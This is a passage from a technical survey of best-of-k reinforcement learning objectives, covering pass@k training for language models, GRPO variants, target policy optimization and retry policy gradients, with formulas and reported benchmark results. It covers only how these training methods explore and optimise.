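Jₖ′(θ) = 9kθ⁹(1 − θ¹⁰)ᵏ⁻¹ − 0.1k(1 − 10θ⁹)(θ − θ¹⁰)ᵏ⁻¹

| Attempts (k) | Slope at θ = 0.5 | Training moves towards the goal if θ starts above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.080 | 0.60 |
| 2 | −0.063 | 0.57 |
| 4 | +0.021 | 0.47 |
| 8 | +0.134 | 0.11 |

At θ = 0.5, at least one of the eight attempts almost always takes the exit, so taking it more often adds very little to the best reward. Reaching the goal still raises the best reward from 0.1 to 1, and the agent is nearly eight times as likely to reach it in eight attempts as in one.

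With ten or more attempts, the slope is positive for every θ between 0 and 1, so the trap is gone. But there is still a plateau where the slope is tiny, about 9 × 10⁻⁸ at θ = 0.1 and k = 10.

If each state has its own probability of going right, two attempts are enough to remove the trap. When both attempts take the exit, the second earns nothing extra, so going right occasionally is worthwhile. If the probability is 0.5 in every later state, the probability in the first state settles near 0.018 instead of falling to zero. The agent therefore keeps visiting the later states and slowly improves there.

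These calculations use exact gradients. An agent that learns from samples still has to reach the goal, and at θ = 0.5 only about one in 130 groups of eight attempts includes a success. Until one does, the agent drifts towards the exit, although the pull is about 16 times weaker than in ordinary training.

### Learning only from the top results

An earlier method also concentrates on the best attempts, but picks them from the whole batch. Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, trained a neural network to write formulas that fit a dataset. Only the best formula matters in such a search, so they maximised the average reward of the top share ε of attempts. If R is an attempt's reward and R_ε is the lowest reward in that top share, the gradient is

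E[(R − R_ε) ∇ log π | R ≥ R_ε],

where π is the probability of the whole formula. In practice, the algorithm finds the threshold in each batch, discards everything below it and subtracts the threshold from the remaining rewards.

Across 12 benchmark formulas with 100 runs each, the method recovered the exact formula in 83.6% of runs, compared with 46.7% for the ordinary policy gradient in an otherwise similar system. For x + x² + … + x⁶, the rates were 100% and 1%. When the target was √x, the method ended with a lower average reward than ordinary training but a better best formula.

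These formulas received graded scores, so the experiment doesn't test sparse rewards. The corridor suggests what would happen with them. With ε at 5% and θ at 0.5, the threshold is 0.1, the reward for leaving. Leaving therefore gets no credit, and only trips to the goal change the policy. But once 5% of attempts reach the goal, the threshold rises to 1, every remaining attempt gets zero weight, and learning stops. By then θ is about 0.74, so ordinary training could take over.

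### Pass@k training for language models

Language models that learn mathematics or programming by reinforcement learning often receive a single mark, 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers call this pass@k. Its gradient is

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that, for a single pass/fail problem, the pass@k gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a number that is never negative, so pass@k training never changes the direction of the update. The reversal in the corridor depended on the competing reward of 0.1.

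When problems share a network, pass@k training does shift weight toward those the model rarely solves. With k = 8, a problem the model solves 1% of the time gets a weight of about 7.5, while one it solves half the time gets 0.06. This works against ray interference, in which a network learns fastest what it can already do fairly well.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, show how to estimate this gradient from n attempts, where n is at least k. Their preferred version considers every possible set of k attempts and credits each attempt with the amount by which it raises the best reward in its set. For a pass/fail reward, an attempt earns credit only in sets where it is the sole success. If c attempts are correct, each correct one gets

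C(n − c, k − 1)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With n = 8 and k = 4, a lone success gets 0.5, each of two successes gets 0.29 and each of four gets 0.06. If six or more attempts are correct, none gets any credit. The estimates are right on average, and the method also handles graded rewards.

They trained models on the easier public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract reasoning tasks, with 16 attempts per puzzle at each step. The table gives results in percent for Gemma 2 9B.

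| Training | Training puzzles solved at least once | New puzzles, one attempt | New puzzles, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (k = 1) | 12.0 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| Ordinary with an entropy bonus | 24.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| k = 4 | 82.3 | 22.0 | 38.2 |
| k = 8 | 84.1 | 26.7 | 44.5 |
| k = 16, earlier method | 22.0 | 6.0 | 10.2 |

Ordinary training stalled, while training on the best of eight attempts raised even the single-attempt success rate 13-fold. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from 3.3% to 29.7%. Each result is an average over three runs. Training continued until the share of solved puzzles had not changed for 1,000 steps, so the ordinary agents had a fair amount of time to improve.

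Walder and Karkhanis think the improvement came from better exploration. But if the puzzles were marked pass or fail, it presumably came from giving hard puzzles more weight before the network had specialised in the easy ones, because the direction of the update for each puzzle would have been the same whether training rewarded single attempts or the best of several.

The poor result for k = 16 shows that more attempts per set aren't always better. When k equals n, only one set is possible, so the algorithm can't average over many overlapping sets, and the estimate becomes noisier. Walder and Karkhanis suggest that this is why the earlier method did worse. A designer who can run 16 attempts may therefore do better by training for the best of four or eight.

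### What happens to single-attempt reliability

The same objective can make individual attempts worse on problems where ordinary training already works. When Walder and Karkhanis tested Gemma 2 9B on the MATH benchmark, training with k = 8 gave a best-of-16 success rate of 48.4%, compared with 42.6% for ordinary training, but lowered the single-attempt rate from 22.2% to 20.7%. In another experiment, they avoided this loss by training with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switching to k = 1.

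Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, apply the idea to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used way of training language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer the advantage

(R − R̄)/σ,

where R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Chen and colleagues first divided the answers into sets of k and gave every answer its set's best reward. They then worked out the average over all possible sets, which removes the noise from choosing sets at random. If w of the N answers are wrong, the share of sets with at least one correct answer is

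R̄ₖ = 1 − C(w, k)/C(N, k),

with standard deviation σₖ = √[R̄ₖ(1 − R̄ₖ)]. The advantages are

correct answer: (1 − R̄ₖ)/σₖ
wrong answer: [1 − R̄ₖ − C(w − 1, k − 1)/C(N − 1, k − 1)]/σₖ

Suppose one of eight answers is correct. With k = 4, the correct answer gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong one gets −0.14, compared with 2.65 and −0.38 in ordinary GRPO. If four are correct, the advantages shrink to 0.12 and −0.12, while ordinary GRPO gives 1 and −1. Updates therefore get smaller as k rises. Chen and colleagues found that the smaller updates slowed learning, but that a higher learning rate could compensate.

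They tested the method on Enigmata, a collection of logic and number puzzles, using two sizes of Qwen2.5. The table shows single-attempt success rates in percent.

| Training | 7B, all puzzles | 7B, cryptography | 32B, all puzzles | 32B, cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.9 | 1.2 | 45.2 | 95.8 |
| Pass@k | 17.9 | 14.0 | 44.5 | 93.8 |
| Pass@k, then ordinary | 30.8 | 96.9 | 46.8 | 95.9 |

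The smaller model had stalled on the cryptography puzzles, and a period of pass@k training got it past that point. The larger model learned the puzzles through ordinary training and gained much less from pass@k training. The two-stage schedule may also have involved more training in total, which would explain part of the difference.

Barakat and colleagues argue that single-attempt performance sometimes falls because pass@k training gives much more weight to hard problems, and the updates for those problems can make the network worse at easy ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model for 500 steps with k = 8. Averaged over five runs, its best-of-eight success rate rose by 1.65 percentage points, from 83.8%, while its single-attempt rate fell by 2.40 points, from 70.1%. The gradients for the two objectives were almost perpendicular at the start of training and pointed partly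 in opposite directions by the end. The effect depends on which problems conflict, so it is compatible with the gains on ARC, where the model could hardly solve anything and its single-attempt rate had little room to fall.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that ordinary training can steer a model away from rare correct solutions that it would otherwise have found with repeated sampling. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a similar effect on two sets of mathematics problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, single-attempt success barely rose, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, so the model became less likely to solve its hardest problems at all.

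### When every attempt fails

Neither GRPO nor its pass@k version can learn from a group in which every answer is wrong. Every reward is zero, and so is the best reward in any set of answers, so both methods give every answer an advantage of zero. If the success rate p is 0.1% and each group has 16 answers, about 98% of groups contain no correct answer.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the model and every group of attempts failed. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports a similar result for finding a path through a graph. All the methods tested failed, including one that trains for the best of several attempts. With one setting, that method penalised wrong answers so heavily that the model ended up repeating a single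 character. The method did work on an easier version of the task, probably because the model failed less often at the start.

When a few groups do contain a success, the algorithm can still make better or worse use of them. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, proposes a method (TPO) that first decides how likely each sampled answer should become and then trains the model to match those probabilities. If pᵢ is an answer's current share of the group's probability and uᵢ is its standardised reward, the target share is

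qᵢ = pᵢ exp(uᵢ)/Σⱼ pⱼ exp(uⱼ).

In a group of eight equally likely answers with one success, the successful answer has a current probability of 12.5% and a target of about 75%. The update shrinks to zero as the model approaches the target. If all eight fail, every uᵢ is zero and the target equals the current probabilities, so the first update from that group is zero, as in GRPO.

Kaddour compared TPO with GRPO on small networks that had to output a sequence of tokens and received a reward only if the whole sequence was right. With sequences of seven tokens, the final error rate was 6.9% for TPO and 14.5% for GRPO. With ten tokens, it was 7.4% and 50.4%. Both methods learned from the same number of attempts, eight per prompt, so this is good evidence that the update itself can cause a stall when successes are rare. On a graph-colouring task with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, GRPO's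 score stayed near zero for 300 steps, while TPO reached an average of about 0.96. The language-model tests covered only three tasks and models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, so it is less clear how much TPO would help larger models.

A further experiment shows that failed groups can still be useful. At the start of training, with eight-token sequences and 32 attempts per prompt, about 90% of groups contained no success. When Kaddour removed groups with identical rewards from GRPO's training data, the algorithm's error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. GRPO made several passes over each batch, and after the successful groups had changed the network, the groups with identical rewards helped to pull it back towards its earlier behaviour. They seem to have kept training stable, although they contained no information about how to succeed.

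### Retries in continuous control

A robot can't easily make several attempts from exactly the same state. Nishimori and Parmas (2026), in *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces*, avoid this by imagining the retries. Their algorithm, ReMAC, samples M possible actions in a state, uses the critic to estimate the value of each, and trains the actor to maximise

E[max{q(s, a₁), …, q(s, a_M)}].

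The robot carries out only one action, so the algorithm needs no resets. It also has no entropy bonus, and the best deterministic policy remains optimal.

The objective can nevertheless encourage varied actions. Suppose an action a earns −a² and the policy's average action is 1. With a single sample, more variation lowers the expected reward. With two samples, a little more variation can raise the expected reward of the better one, because it tends to land closer to zero. Nishimori and Parmas prove that, if the critic is fixed and smooth, the objective increases the spread of actions whenever that spread is small enough and the critic's slope at the average action is not zero. If the critic is flat because the agent has never seen a reward, all M actions have the same estimated value, so taking the best of them makes no difference.

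On seven standard tasks, ReMAC performed about as well as soft actor-critic. Using more than one action sample per state made the policy more random on six of them, but the agent didn't consistently visit a wider range of states. ReMAC also took longer to train. On one task, it took 1 hour 33 minutes with eight samples per state, compared with 1 hour 3 minutes for soft actor-critic.

Nishimori and Parmas also tested a sparse version of Reacher, in which the arm earned a reward of 1 for every step its fingertip spent within 0.01 units of the target. The highest possible return was 50, and a random policy averaged 0.15. The table gives the average over ten runs, with the standard error.

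| Algorithm | Return |
|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 29.2 ± 1.7 |
| ReMAC, M = 1 | 28.6 ± 2.4 |
| ReMAC, M = 2 | 32.4 ± 1.4 |
| ReMAC, M = 4 | 31.5 ± 1.2 |
| ReMAC, M = 8 | 27.9 ± 1.7 |

The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and ReMAC without retries (M = 1) did about as well as soft actor-critic. Ordinary random actions were evidently enough to find the target, so the test can't show whether retries would help in a task like DeepSea, where the agent must make many correct choices in a row before it gets any reward.
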